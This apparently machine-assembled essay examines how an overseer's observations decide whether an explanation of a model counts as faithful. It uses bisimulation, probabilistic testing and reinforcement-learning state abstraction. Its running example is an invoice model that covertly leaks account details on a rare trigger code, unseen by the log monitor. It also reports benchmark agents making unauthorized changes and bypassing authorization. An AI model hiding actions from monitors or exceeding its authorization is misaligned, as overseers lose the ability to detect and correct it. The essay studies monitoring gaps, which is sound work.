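# How What an Overseer Can Distinguish Decides Which Model Behaviours Count as Explained

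## Explanations, observers and the differences they ignore

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, turn inputs into outputs through millions or billions of small numerical operations that no human designed individually. Interpretability research tries to explain what those operations do together. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network for a short algorithm that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes such algorithms as "faithful simplifications" of the network's details. Any simplification omits some details, and whether it still counts as faithful depends on whether the person checking it can see, or cares about, those details.

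The *observer* is whoever does the checking. An *overseer* is an observer who is also responsible for the model's safety, such as an engineer who reads its logs or a second AI model that monitors the first. Theoretical computer science, reinforcement learning and the study of causation each have a detailed account of which differences a simpler description may ignore, but these accounts differ. A toy case with eight inputs is enough to show why this matters.

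### An invoice checker

Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices. Three yes/no facts describe each invoice: whether the amount is high (a), whether the company knows the supplier (b), and whether the invoice carries a certain rare supplier code (c). The model rejects an invoice when a = 1 and b = 0, and approves all others. But when it approves an invoice with c = 1, it also sends account details to an outside address. The overseer's log records only "approve" or "reject" for each invoice.

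A researcher studies the model and offers an explanation: reject if the amount is high and the supplier unknown, otherwise approve.

| a | b | c | What the model does | Log entry | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | approves | approve | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approves and copies details out | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approves | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approves and copies details out | approve | approve |
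| 1 | 0 | 0 | rejects | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | rejects | reject | reject |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approves | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approves and copies details out | approve | approve |

If we distinguish only the outputs that the log distinguishes, the rule agrees with the model on all 8 inputs. If we also count "approve and copy" as a separate output, the rule agrees on only 5 of 8, because the model gives that output on three invoices and the rule never does. The score changes because we distinguish more outputs, although the model and the rule stay the same.

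No rule that uses only a and b can do better than five out of eight. Three combinations of a and b lead to approval, and in each of them the model copies when c = 1 and does not when c = 0. A rule that ignores c must give the same answer for both invoices, so it gets at least one invoice wrong for each of the three combinations.

The score also counts each kind of invoice once. If the code appears on one invoice in a thousand, the rule matches the model on at least 99.9% of real traffic, even with copying counted.

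### Classes, partitions and what a verdict can depend on

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) defines the vocabulary in a form that suits AI evaluation. Let s be one thing to be judged, here one run of the model on one invoice. An observer is a function P that maps s to what the observer perceives, P(s). Two runs s and s′ are equivalent for that observer when P(s) = P(s′). Runs that are equivalent to one another form a *class*, and the classes form a *partition*, meaning that every run belongs to exactly one class. A *coarse-graining* is any rule that treats many detailed things as one and so produces a partition. The log partitions the runs into two classes, one for the two rejected invoices and one for the six approved.

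If an observer computes a verdict f from percepts alone, so that f(s) = g(P(s)) for some procedure g, then f has the same value for everything in a class of the partition. Most of what follows depends on this fact. When P(s) = P(s′), g receives the same input and returns the same output, however good g is. An overseer could give the log to a forensic accountant or to the strongest AI model available, and invoices 110 and 111 would still get the same verdict, because both left the word "approve" in the log. A year of entries would not help either, because the copying never alters an entry. A new source of information might help, but adding one changes P.

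Suppose the company adds a traffic monitor that registers only whether account details left the building. Its partition puts the three copying runs in one class and the other five in another. One partition *refines* another when each of its classes lies inside a class of the other, so that it keeps every difference the other keeps. Neither the log's partition nor the monitor's refines the other, because the log merges honest approvals with leaks and the monitor merges honest approvals with rejections. Someone who reads both can sort the runs into three classes, of sizes two, three and three. This partition, which Mahran calls the join of the other two, refines them both.

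Observers therefore cannot all be ranked on a single scale by how much they distinguish, but there are two extremes. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) treats observers as functions on strings of symbols. At the bottom is a trivial observer, which cannot tell any two strings apart, and at the top is a complete observer, which can tell all of them apart.

The last term, *quotient*, means the smaller system that results from replacing each class with a single state. Merging the eight invoices whenever they agree on a and b leaves four states. If the output is the log entry, each state has one definite output, so the quotient works as a system in its own right. It is the researcher's rule in table form. If copying also counts as an output, the quotient fails, because the state for "high amount, known supplier" would need two different outputs, approve and approve-and-copy.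 Splitting the classes by c would fix this, as would going back to not counting the copying.

### Faithful to what?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the term "faithful interpretability" to a work from 1985 and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. For explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as the invoice rule, they describe a measure called fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the explanation makes the same decision as the model, so the 8/8 and the 5/8 are fidelity scores.

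Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model, so it "by definition loses information", and it must disagree with the model on some inputs. They would prefer researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than look for counterexamples. The advice is sensible, but lost information causes a disagreement only when it affects a difference that somebody counts. The invoice rule drops c altogether, yet it never disagrees with the model in the log's vocabulary.

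From here on, a *faithful explanation* relative to a partition is a simpler description that agrees with the model on every difference the partition keeps. The researcher's rule is faithful relative to the log but not relative to the log and traffic monitor together, and it is neither faithful nor unfaithful apart from a choice of partition.

Some researchers would dispute that last step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, a network adds three numbers without error, but someone who sees only the sums can't tell whether it adds the first two and then the third or does something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi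 hold that the network's internal structure determines one ideal explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take an interpretation to depend on a chosen level of abstraction, and they cite earlier work in which one network mechanism fits several algorithms and one algorithm fits several mechanisms. Their position is closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's than it looks. Even if a single complete account exists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires only that the steps "closely match" over some set of data, so someone still has to specify how closely and on which data.

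### Where the merging happens

An explanation or a check can merge different inputs, different internal states of the model, or different outputs. The researcher's rule merges inputs because it ignores c, and the log merges outputs. Fixing one does not fix the other. A longer rule that adds "and copy the details out when c = 1" scores 8 of 8 in both vocabularies, but an overseer who has only the log cannot tell that it is better than the short one. An overseer who can see the copying but reads only a and b will see no pattern in the leaks.

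Averaging over inputs is a kind of merging, and it can hide a lot. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examines circuits, which are small parts of a network thought to perform one task. In the best-studied task, GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of the rest of the network with averages and see whether the behaviour persists. One circuit traced by hand scored 0.956 on the usual measure, on which the full model scores 1.

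Zhang and colleagues split the prompts by whether the full model had answered correctly. The four circuits they tested this way agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could disagree with the model on every error and its average agreement would fall by less than one percentage point.

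The errors were systematic. When the researchers restored 63 small pieces that the hand-traced circuit had left out, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, though it lost 0.41 points on the correct answers. On a task about completing program documentation, however, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better than successes, so the gap between the two is not universal.

Suppose that halfway through its computation the invoice model holds two pieces of information, that it will approve and that the code is present. A *probe* is a test or trained reader applied to the model's behaviour or internal state. A probe that picks up only the approval would give the same reading for two states that both lead to approval but differ in whether the code is present. Mahran concludes more generally that different readings prove that the states differ, but equal readings prove that they are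 the same only if the probe loses none of the information in what it reads.

Language models give real cases. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, start from the observation that two internal states can yield the same answer now and different answers after a later request, say to invert a relation or run the next step of a program. They therefore compare states by the answers that follow from a whole bank of such operations. The classes that come out depend on the bank. If equivalence means exactly equal responses, adding an operation can split a class but can never rejoin two states that have already come apart. (In their experiments Ma and colleagues settle for responses that are close on average, which is looser.)

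A circuit's score also depends on how finely researchers describe the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored circuits in two ways. The strict method keeps only the connections that the search method selected. The lenient method, which they say most studies use, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high lenient score is weak evidence that the selected connections suffice.

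**Outputs.** Cases much like the invoice log arise in tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that under ordinary scoring, an agent that finishes a task by bypassing authorization gets the same mark as one that follows every required step.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests eleven language models on 201 office tasks and separately checks whether the user had authorized each change an agent made. In a typical failure, the agent cancels the one meeting the user named and also the rest of the series. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized change. This falls to 4.1% when deliberately ambiguous requests are excluded. In those cases, the agent should have asked a question, and the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal at nearly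 the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%) but made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, a difference that a success score alone would not show. The benchmark checks only whether changes were authorized, so these figures don't measure how much harm the extra changes would do.

### Who or what should choose the classes

Merging can still be justified. Anyone with a network's weights can step through every multiplication, but, as the Stanford post notes, this doesn't tell them whether the model is safe to deploy. Dropping the right detail can even improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at something because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

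Views differ on what should determine the partition, and there are five main ones. The first uses the observer's tests, so two states share a class when no available test can tell them apart, now or later. Bisimulation makes this idea exact. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the partition usually depends on the task, and states merge when they are alike in what matters for earning reward. Causal abstraction uses interventions, and Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, hold that merging variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. A fourth view uses the system's own dynamics, grouping states so that the present class is enough to predict the next one. On the fifth view, the partition depends on possible harm, and an overseer should keep two behaviours apart whenever confusing them could do serious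 damage, however rarely they differ.

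## The view that the observer's tests decide: bisimulation

On the first view, two systems are the same for an observer if they respond alike to every test the observer could run on them, now or later. An explanation for that observer can then treat them as the same without leaving anything out. If an explanation also had to get right some difference that no available test reveals, nobody in the observer's position could check whether it had. Two rival explanations that disagreed only on that difference would fit every possible result equally well. The view covers every test the overseer could run, including those never run, so matching responses in a quick check are not enough.

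The idea comes from the theory of programs that interact with their surroundings. Van Glabbeek (1990) argued in *The Linear Time* that the aspects of a system's behaviour that matter depend on where it will run and what its user cares about, and that theorists should therefore work out which notion of equivalence suits each use rather than look for the true one. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, describe the usual set-up, in which the system is a black box with buttons and a hidden internal state. Two systems count as equivalent if the tester cannot tell them apart, so a more powerful tester gives a stricter equivalence.

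### What a spectator misses

A *labelled transition system* consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of steps. A step s –a→ t means that in state s the system can perform action a and end up in state t. Several steps with the same action may lead out of the same state, and the definition does not specify which one the system will take.

A *trace* of a state is a sequence of actions the system can perform from that state. Two states are *trace equivalent* if they have the same set of traces. Trace equivalence suits an observer who only watches a display showing the name of each action as it happens.

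Suppose two systems handle invoices, and let a stand for opening an invoice, b for paying it and c for refusing it. The first system opens the invoice and can then still do either, written a(b + c). The second chooses as it opens the invoice, so afterwards it can only pay or only refuse, written ab + ac. Both have the same traces (the empty trace, a, ab and ac), so the spectator has to call them the same.

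A different observer can block any action. If she blocks refusals, the first system opens its invoice and pays, but the second sometimes opens the invoice and gets stuck because it has already moved to a state where it can only refuse. This difference matters to anyone who wants to steer the system, even though it never appears in a record of undisturbed runs.

Another observer can't block anything but can copy the system in the middle of a run. He copies it just after it opens the invoice. If one copy pays and the other refuses, he must have the first system.

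Two further pairs of systems from van Glabbeek show how these abilities compare. The system ab + a sometimes stops after a, while ab never does. The systems a(bc + bd) and abc + abd differ only in whether the choice between c and d is still open after a.

| What the observer can do | a(b + c) and ab + ac | ab and ab + a | a(bc + bd) and abc + abd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the actions (trace equivalence) | same | same | same |
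| Watch, block actions and see when the system is stuck (failure equivalence) | different | different | same |
| Watch and copy the system mid-run (simulation equivalence) | different | same | different |
| Copy it and also establish, at any point, that a whole course of future events is impossible (bisimilarity) | different | different | different |

The blocking observer and the copying observer each see something the other misses, just as neither the invoice log nor the traffic monitor refines the other. Van Glabbeek's 1990 spectrum has eleven equivalences, with trace equivalence the coarsest and bisimilarity the finest. His later survey, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen.

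### Bisimulation and the tests behind it

A relation R between states is a *bisimulation* if it meets two conditions whenever it relates s to t:

1. for every step s –a→ s′ there is a step t –a→ t′ such that R relates s′ to t′;
2. for every step t –a→ t′ there is a step s –a→ s′ such that R relates s′ to t′.

If the states carry labels that the observer can read, s and t must also have the same label. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

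Bisimulation can be described as a game. An attacker takes a step from either state, and a defender must take a step with the same action from the other. Play then continues from the two states they have reached. The original states are bisimilar if the defender can always match the attacker's step. In the classic pair, the attacker opens an invoice in a(b + c). The defender must open one in ab + ac, which commits it to, say, paying. The attacker then refuses, and the defender cannot match that step.

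The definition mentions steps and relations but no tests. The *Hennessy-Milner theorem*, which Hennessy and Milner published in 1985, connects bisimulation to tests. It uses a logic whose statements describe a state. A later version of the logic, which replaces "not" with "false", builds these statements from "true", "false", "and", "or" and two operators. ⟨a⟩φ means that some a-step leads to a state where φ holds, and [a]φ means that every a-step leads to such a state. The theorem says that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same statements, provided that each state in the system has only finitely many successors under each action.

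The easy half of the theorem is that states which can match each other's steps at every stage satisfy the same statements. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) gives a computer-checkable proof of the whole theorem, using the standard argument for the other half. Suppose s and t satisfy the same statements, but s has a step s –a→ s′ that t cannot match. There are only finitely many states t₁, …, tₙ that t can reach by an a-step, and for each tᵢ some statement φᵢ is true at s′ and false at tᵢ. Then ⟨a⟩(φ₁ and … and φₙ) is true at s and false at t, which contradicts the assumption.

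So whenever two states are not bisimilar, some finite statement separates them. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true and ⟨c⟩true) separates the classic pair. It means that after some a, both b and c are possible. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021) gives a distinguishing formula of this form. An overseer who doubts that two systems are the same can therefore ask for a statement that is true of one and false of the other. If no such statement exists, this logic cannot express the overseer's doubt.

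The theorem fails without the finiteness condition. Suppose the system can enter a chain of any finite length from one state, and can enter all of these chains and an endless one from a second state. Each statement covers only finitely many steps, so no statement distinguishes the two states. But they are not bisimilar, because an attacker who enters the endless chain can keep moving after any finite chain has ended. The theorem also extends to states with readable labels, which the invoice agent will need. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) proves this extension on the condition that bisimilar states have the same labels.

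*Generalized Equivalence Checking of Concurrent Programs* (Bisping, 2025) describes, in the chapter *Context*, an observer who could check all these statements. This observer can copy the state of a running system and try every way in which it might continue. Copying is ordinary for software, even if it is unusual for a vending machine. Someone with a language model's weights and the transcript so far can rerun the model from that point as often as they like, though this does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. Trying every continuation is harder. To establish that an agent *cannot* leak data after a certain step, the overseer must be sure they have seen every continuation, and if the system chooses its words at random, even a long run of clean samples does not prove this.

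### When steps have probabilities

For systems that move at random, Larsen and Skou changed the definition in 1991 so that probabilities have to match. Let P(s, a, u) be the probability that action a takes the system from s to u. An equivalence relation is a probabilistic bisimulation if, for any two related states s and t, every action a and every class C of the relation,

Σ P(s, a, u) = Σ P(t, a, u), where both sums run over all u in C.

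Related states may move to different states, as long as they enter each class with the same total probability. For systems without actions, mathematicians call this condition lumpability. Larsen and Skou proved that two states are related in this way if and only if they satisfy the same statements of a probabilistic Hennessy-Milner logic, and also if and only if they pass every test in a certain class with equal probability. Van Breugel and colleagues extended the second result to systems with a continuum of states and showed that simpler tests suffice. Each of these tests is a finite tree of actions, in effect a trace with branch points where the tester copies the system.

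Probabilistic bisimulation can separate two agents that differ only in when they make a random choice. Suppose two agents each open an invoice, check it, and then pay or refuse with equal probability. The first settles the outcome at random while opening the invoice, and the second while checking it. Records of completed runs show the same frequencies for both. But an observer who copies each agent just after it opens the invoice can tell them apart, because two copies of the first agent always end the same way, while two copies of the second end differently half the time.

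An auditor who has only the archive cannot copy the process. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) proved that an observer who applies finite statistical tests to recorded runs can distinguish processes only up to trace distribution equivalence, which compares only the probabilities of action sequences. Bisimulation separates some processes that such an auditor cannot tell apart, so the view that tests decide leads to bisimulation only for an observer who can copy the process.

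Bisimulation still has a practical advantage. *Minimal and Canonical Quotients for Simulation Equivalences* (Costa Martins and Willemse, 2026) explains that merging all bisimilar states of an ordinary transition system gives a smallest equivalent system, which is unique apart from renaming and can be found in polynomial time. With trace equivalence there can be several different smallest systems, and finding one is PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method is fast on large cases. Two researchers explaining the same model to a spectator could then arrive at different explanations that are equally small and faithful. The bisimulation quotient is also safe for the spectator, since bisimilar states always have the same traces, though it may be larger than the spectator needs.

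### Partition refinement on the invoice agent

The method for finding the classes is *partition refinement*. We can illustrate it with the stage that follows the invoice agent's decision.

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| approved, clean | closed, with probability 1 |
| approved and copied | fraud alert with probability 0.1, closed with probability 0.9 |
| rejected | closed, with probability 1 |
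| closed | nothing, final |
| fraud alert | nothing, final |

As before, the log contains "approve" for both kinds of approval. The method starts with one class of states for each label the observer can read. For each state, it then adds up the probability of moving into each class. If two states in the same class have different totals, it splits the class. It repeats this with the new classes until no class needs splitting.

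**Alerts are visible.** The labels put the two approved states in one class and give rejected, closed and fraud alert a class each. On the first pass, the clean approval moves to "closed" with probability 1, while the copied approval moves to "closed" with probability 0.9 and to "fraud alert" with probability 0.1, so the approved class splits. All five states are now in separate classes, so the second pass changes nothing and the method stops. An explanation for this observer has to distinguish the two approvals, even though the log entry at the moment of approval is the same.

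**The log records alerts as "closed".** There are now three starting classes: the two approved states, rejected, and the two final states. The clean approval moves into the final class with probability 1, and so does the copied approval (0.1 + 0.9 = 1). The first pass splits no class, and later passes would repeat the same sums, so the two approvals stay merged. The quotient has three states, approved, rejected and closed, and is a complete and faithful account of the agent for anyone who reads this log.

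A small change to the second case shows how each pass carries a difference one step back from the label that reveals it. Suppose the log still records an alert as "closed", but each alert leads to a "refund" entry a month later. The first pass leaves the approvals together and separates the two "closed" states, because only one leads to a refund. The second pass splits the approvals, because they enter the two new classes with different probabilities.

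Another observer might record only how cases end and ignore what the agent decided. Then all three decisions start in one class, and the first pass separates the copied approval from the clean approval and the rejection, which stay together. This gives the same grouping as the traffic monitor.

In all four cases, bisimulation keeps only the differences that eventually change the probability of some label the observer chose to record. The size and importance of a difference don't matter, so a one-in-a-million chance of an alert would split the approvals just as a one-in-ten chance would. Reinforcement learning uses the same construction with rewards in place of labels, which changes which differences are kept.

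A difference that splits a class may still take a long time to notice. If each copied invoice has a one-in-ten chance of raising an alert, there is about a 5% chance that 29 in a row raise none. If the rare supplier code appears on one approved invoice in a thousand, the company will process around 29,000 approvals before it reaches 29 copied invoices.

The method also needs the transition table, with the two approvals on separate lines. Somebody who knew the agent's internals wrote that table, and the overseer could not have written it from the log. The method works out how much the log could ever reveal, which is nothing when alerts look like closures. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, make the general point that if two models with hidden states and random visible outputs produce the same distribution of outputs, no amount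 of data from that distribution can separate them.

### An observer with limited memory

Bisimulation assumes a tester with unlimited memory and time. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, studies what happens when both are limited. The setting is a partially observable decision problem, where an agent chooses actions and receives observations but never sees the underlying state. The probes are finite-state controllers with at most m memory states. At each of T steps, a controller chooses an action based on its current memory state, receives an observation, and updates its memory state. In Nixon's main family of probes, the controllers can also use a clock.

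A history is the sequence of observations so far. Two histories are equivalent for a family of controllers if each controller in the family, on taking over, would produce the same probabilities of all later observations after one history as after the other. Nixon also measures how close two histories are when they are not equivalent. For each controller, Nixon takes the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of later observations, which is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the histories is the largest of these values across the family.

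For a fixed family of controllers, merging equivalent histories gives a quotient model in which every controller in the family receives the same observations with the same probabilities as before. Nixon proves that no other model built from histories does this with fewer classes, and that any such model with equally few classes is the same up to relabelling. The paper's title refers to a classical theorem about automata, in which two strings are merged when no continuation distinguishes them. Here, the continuations are whatever a limited controller can do. The first view depends most on there being a single simplest faithful description for each kind of observer, and this result establishes that there is one.

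For some purposes this description loses nothing. If a score depends only on the actions and observations, the quotient preserves its expected value exactly for every controller with a clock. Any other reward falls under a bound:

|V − Ṽ| ≤ L_R · T · ε

V is a controller's expected total reward in the original problem, and Ṽ is its expected total reward in the quotient. ε is the largest distance between any two histories that the quotient merges. L_R is the most that the expected reward can change per unit change in the later observations. At each step, the quotient's predictions are off by at most ε, so the expected reward is off by at most L_R · ε. The proof adds up this bound over the T steps.

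The bound is useful when rewards follow observations closely, but they don't in the Tiger problem, a standard small test. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The player can listen, for −1 point, or open a door, for +10 points if it is the safe one and −100 if it isn't. The reward depends on where the tiger is, which the player never observes directly. Nixon puts L_R at up to 110, the whole range from −100 to +10, and calls the bound vacuous. At ε = 1 the bound excludes nothing, because two totals over T steps can never differ by more than 110 · T. At ε = 0.1 and four steps it still allows an error of 44 points, while the best expected total in Nixon's four-step test is −4.

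Even 110 looks too low. Nixon remarks that L_R can be arbitrarily large when rewards depend on hidden differences. Under the usual rules of Tiger, opening a door resets the game. A controller might listen once and then open the left door. Its expected reward depends heavily on which side it heard the tiger, but its observations after the reset don't. The distance between the two distributions of later observations is therefore zero, and multiplying zero by any finite number can't cover the gap in reward.

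Nixon found no loss of reward on Tiger at any horizon from 2 to 10 steps, despite the empty bound. This is weaker support than it seems, because merging histories can barely reduce the reward of a controller that ignores them. The controllers he tested had a single memory state, so their actions could depend on the time step but not on what they had heard, and the best of them listened every time.

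The damage from the invoice agent's leaks, like the reward in the Tiger example, depends on something the observations don't settle. If the log shows "closed" after both a clean approval and a copied one, the later entries are the same in both cases, but the harm differs. The quotient is exact for anything computed from the log, but it provides no guarantee about the leaks.

### Tests that nobody thought of

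An observer runs only the tests they think of, so their classes do not reflect differences that only other tests would reveal. In a small example by Nixon, a system has one of two histories, and a controller can choose action A or B at each step. A controller that always chooses A gets the same later observations from both histories, and so does one that always chooses B. But if the controller tosses a coin at every step, a quarter of the time it sees outcome X after the first history and a different outcome, Y, after the second. An auditor who tried each action separately would declare the two histories the same. An AI agent could similarly behave well under each kind of request on its own and badly under a mixture.

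The natural reply is to enlarge the set of tests. If one family of controllers contains another, the larger family's partition refines the smaller one's, so new tests can only split classes. As the limits on memory and time go away, the quotient approaches the one that bisimulation gives. Nixon also bounds the error from using too small a family. If δ is the largest difference between the two families' distances for any pair of histories, the error for controllers in the larger family is at most L_R · T · (ε + δ).

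Omitting tests can make a considerable difference. On Tiger with ten steps there are 2,047 histories. Simple controllers without a clock sort them into 56 classes, and controllers with a clock sort them into 1,024. The gap δ between the two families rises from 0.49 at two steps to 3.50 at ten. Computing δ requires running the larger family as well, so the bound covers only the omission of tests that somebody has already thought of.

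The families also grow quickly as controllers get more memory. Tiger has three actions and two possible sounds, and by Nixon's formula this allows 3 controllers with one memory state, 144 with two, 19,683 with three and more than five million with four. Most of them are redundant. On a four-step version of Tiger, 5 well-chosen controllers out of 147 recovered the full partition, and on a small grid-navigation problem 3 out of 6,405 did. This is encouraging for anyone who can run only a limited number of tests on a real system, but Nixon confirmed that these few controllers were enough by comparing them with the complete set. How to predict which few tests will be enough, without running the others, remains an open problem in the paper.

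More tests of the same kind don't help when a difference never reaches an observation. If the log records alerts as "closed", a controller with more memory and a longer horizon finds the same entries with the same probabilities after both kinds of approval. Only a new label will separate them, such as one from a traffic monitor or a separate line for alerts. A defender of the view can fairly answer that adding a sensor also enlarges the set of tests. But the theory covers what follows from a given set of labels and tests, not which set an overseer ought to have. The company's reason for paying for a traffic monitor has to come from what it wants the agent to do or fears it might do.

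## The view that the task decides: state abstraction in reinforcement learning

If a company buys a traffic monitor because of what it wants its agent to do, perhaps the agent's task can decide which differences count. On this second view, an explanation should keep whatever bears on doing the task well and may drop the rest. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, which needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are. New wallpaper in the kitchen doesn't affect the job, so a description that treats the kitchen before and after redecoration as the same state omits nothing the robot could use.

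In reinforcement learning, the number of states in a problem grows very quickly with the number of variables. *State abstraction* merges states so that a program has fewer of them to plan or learn with. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires an abstraction to allow near-optimal behaviour, be easy to find, and shorten planning or learning. The first requirement determines which differences between states the abstraction must keep.

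### Rewards in place of labels

The standard model of a task is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for taking that action there. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy picks an action in each state. Its value from a state is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some discount factor γ below 1. V*(s) is the highest value any policy achieves from s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards:

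Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), where the sum runs over all s′.

For example, suppose the invoice agent's state consists of two facts, a (high amount) and b (known supplier), and the agent earns points as follows.

| State | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | −1 |

Correct decisions on high amounts count double, and the agent loses a point for turning away a known supplier. Whatever the agent decides, the next invoice is equally likely to be any of the four kinds. An optimal agent earns 1.5 points per invoice on average, which gives a discounted total of 15 with γ = 0.9.

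Givan, Dean and Greig proposed in 2003 that two states s and t may share a class when, for every action a and every class C,

1. r(s, a) = r(t, a), and
2. a leads from s and from t into C with the same total probability.

The second condition is Larsen and Skou's, and the first replaces labels with rewards. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) had already adapted a method for shrinking automata. Their version finds the coarsest suitable partition and uses it to build a smaller decision process that can be solved instead of the original.

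The kitchen example passes both tests. The robot's reward depends only on the dishes, and the wallpaper doesn't affect the chance that a plate comes out clean. If there are 20 possible wallpapers and 1,000 arrangements of dishes, ignoring the wallpaper reduces 20,000 states to 1,000, and the best policy for the smaller problem is also best for the larger one.

### Five levels of merging

These conditions preserve everything about the task's rewards and dynamics, which is more than an agent needs to act well. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the many earlier proposals into five levels. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the levels and the guarantees for each. In the table, planning means computing a policy from known rewards and probabilities, and Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates Q* from experience.

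| States merge when they agree on | Classes for the invoice agent | Planning in the merged problem | Q-learning in the merged problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the chance of entering each class (full model) | 4 | optimal | optimal |
| The value of each action under every policy | 4 | optimal | optimal |
| The optimal value of each action, Q* | 4 | optimal | optimal |
| The best action and its value | 3 | optimal | estimates may never settle, but the action they rank first is optimal |
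| The best action | 2 | can fail | can fail |

The fourth level merges the two low-amount invoices because in both the agent should approve and the optimal value is 14.5. But wrongly rejecting the invoice loses one point more if the company knows the supplier, and the merged state no longer shows this. Walsh and colleagues have a similar case in a small grid world, where one action changes a colour and carries a penalty that depends on the present colour. An optimal agent has no reason to take that action. Merging by Q* keeps the colour, while merging by best action and value drops it. Dropping it is fine for someone who expects the agent to behave optimally, but an overseer who worries about mistakes would want to know in which states they lose more reward.

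At the fifth level, all three kinds of invoice that the agent should approve fall into one class. This does no harm here, because the agent's decisions don't affect which invoice comes next. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show how merging states by best action can go wrong when decisions do affect what comes next. Their agent makes two moves. One option for the first move earns 0 and leads to a rich state, where either move earns 3. The other earns 1 and leads to a poor state, where the better move earns 1 and the other earns 0. The better move in the poor state is also a best move in the rich one, where both moves are equally good, so merging by best action combines the two states. Both first moves then seem to lead to the same state, so the agent chooses the one that earns 1 immediately and collects 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 0 + 3 = 3.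 The fourth level avoids this mistake by keeping the states separate, because the rich state is worth 3 and the poor one 1.

A partition that is fine enough to state the best policy can therefore still be too coarse to use for finding it. Similarly, an explanation such as "in these states, do this" may correctly describe an optimal agent, but anyone who uses those classes of states to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently can be wrong.

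### States that are nearly alike

Exact conditions are fragile. If two states lead to the same prize with probabilities 0.50 and 0.49, the second condition separates them, even if both numbers are rough estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a natural version is

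d(s, t) = max over a of [ (1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

W is the Wasserstein distance that Nixon also uses. Here d itself measures how far probability has to move, so it appears on both sides of the equation. To compute it, one starts with every distance at zero and applies the right-hand side again and again. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it limits how much their optimal values can differ:

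|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − γ).

Suppose the prize is worth 1, a dead end is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. The distance between the prize state and the dead end is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two states that lead to them differ by 0.01 in their probability of reaching the prize, so the distance between those two states is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009. Dividing by 0.1 shows that their values differ by at most 0.009, which is also the true difference.

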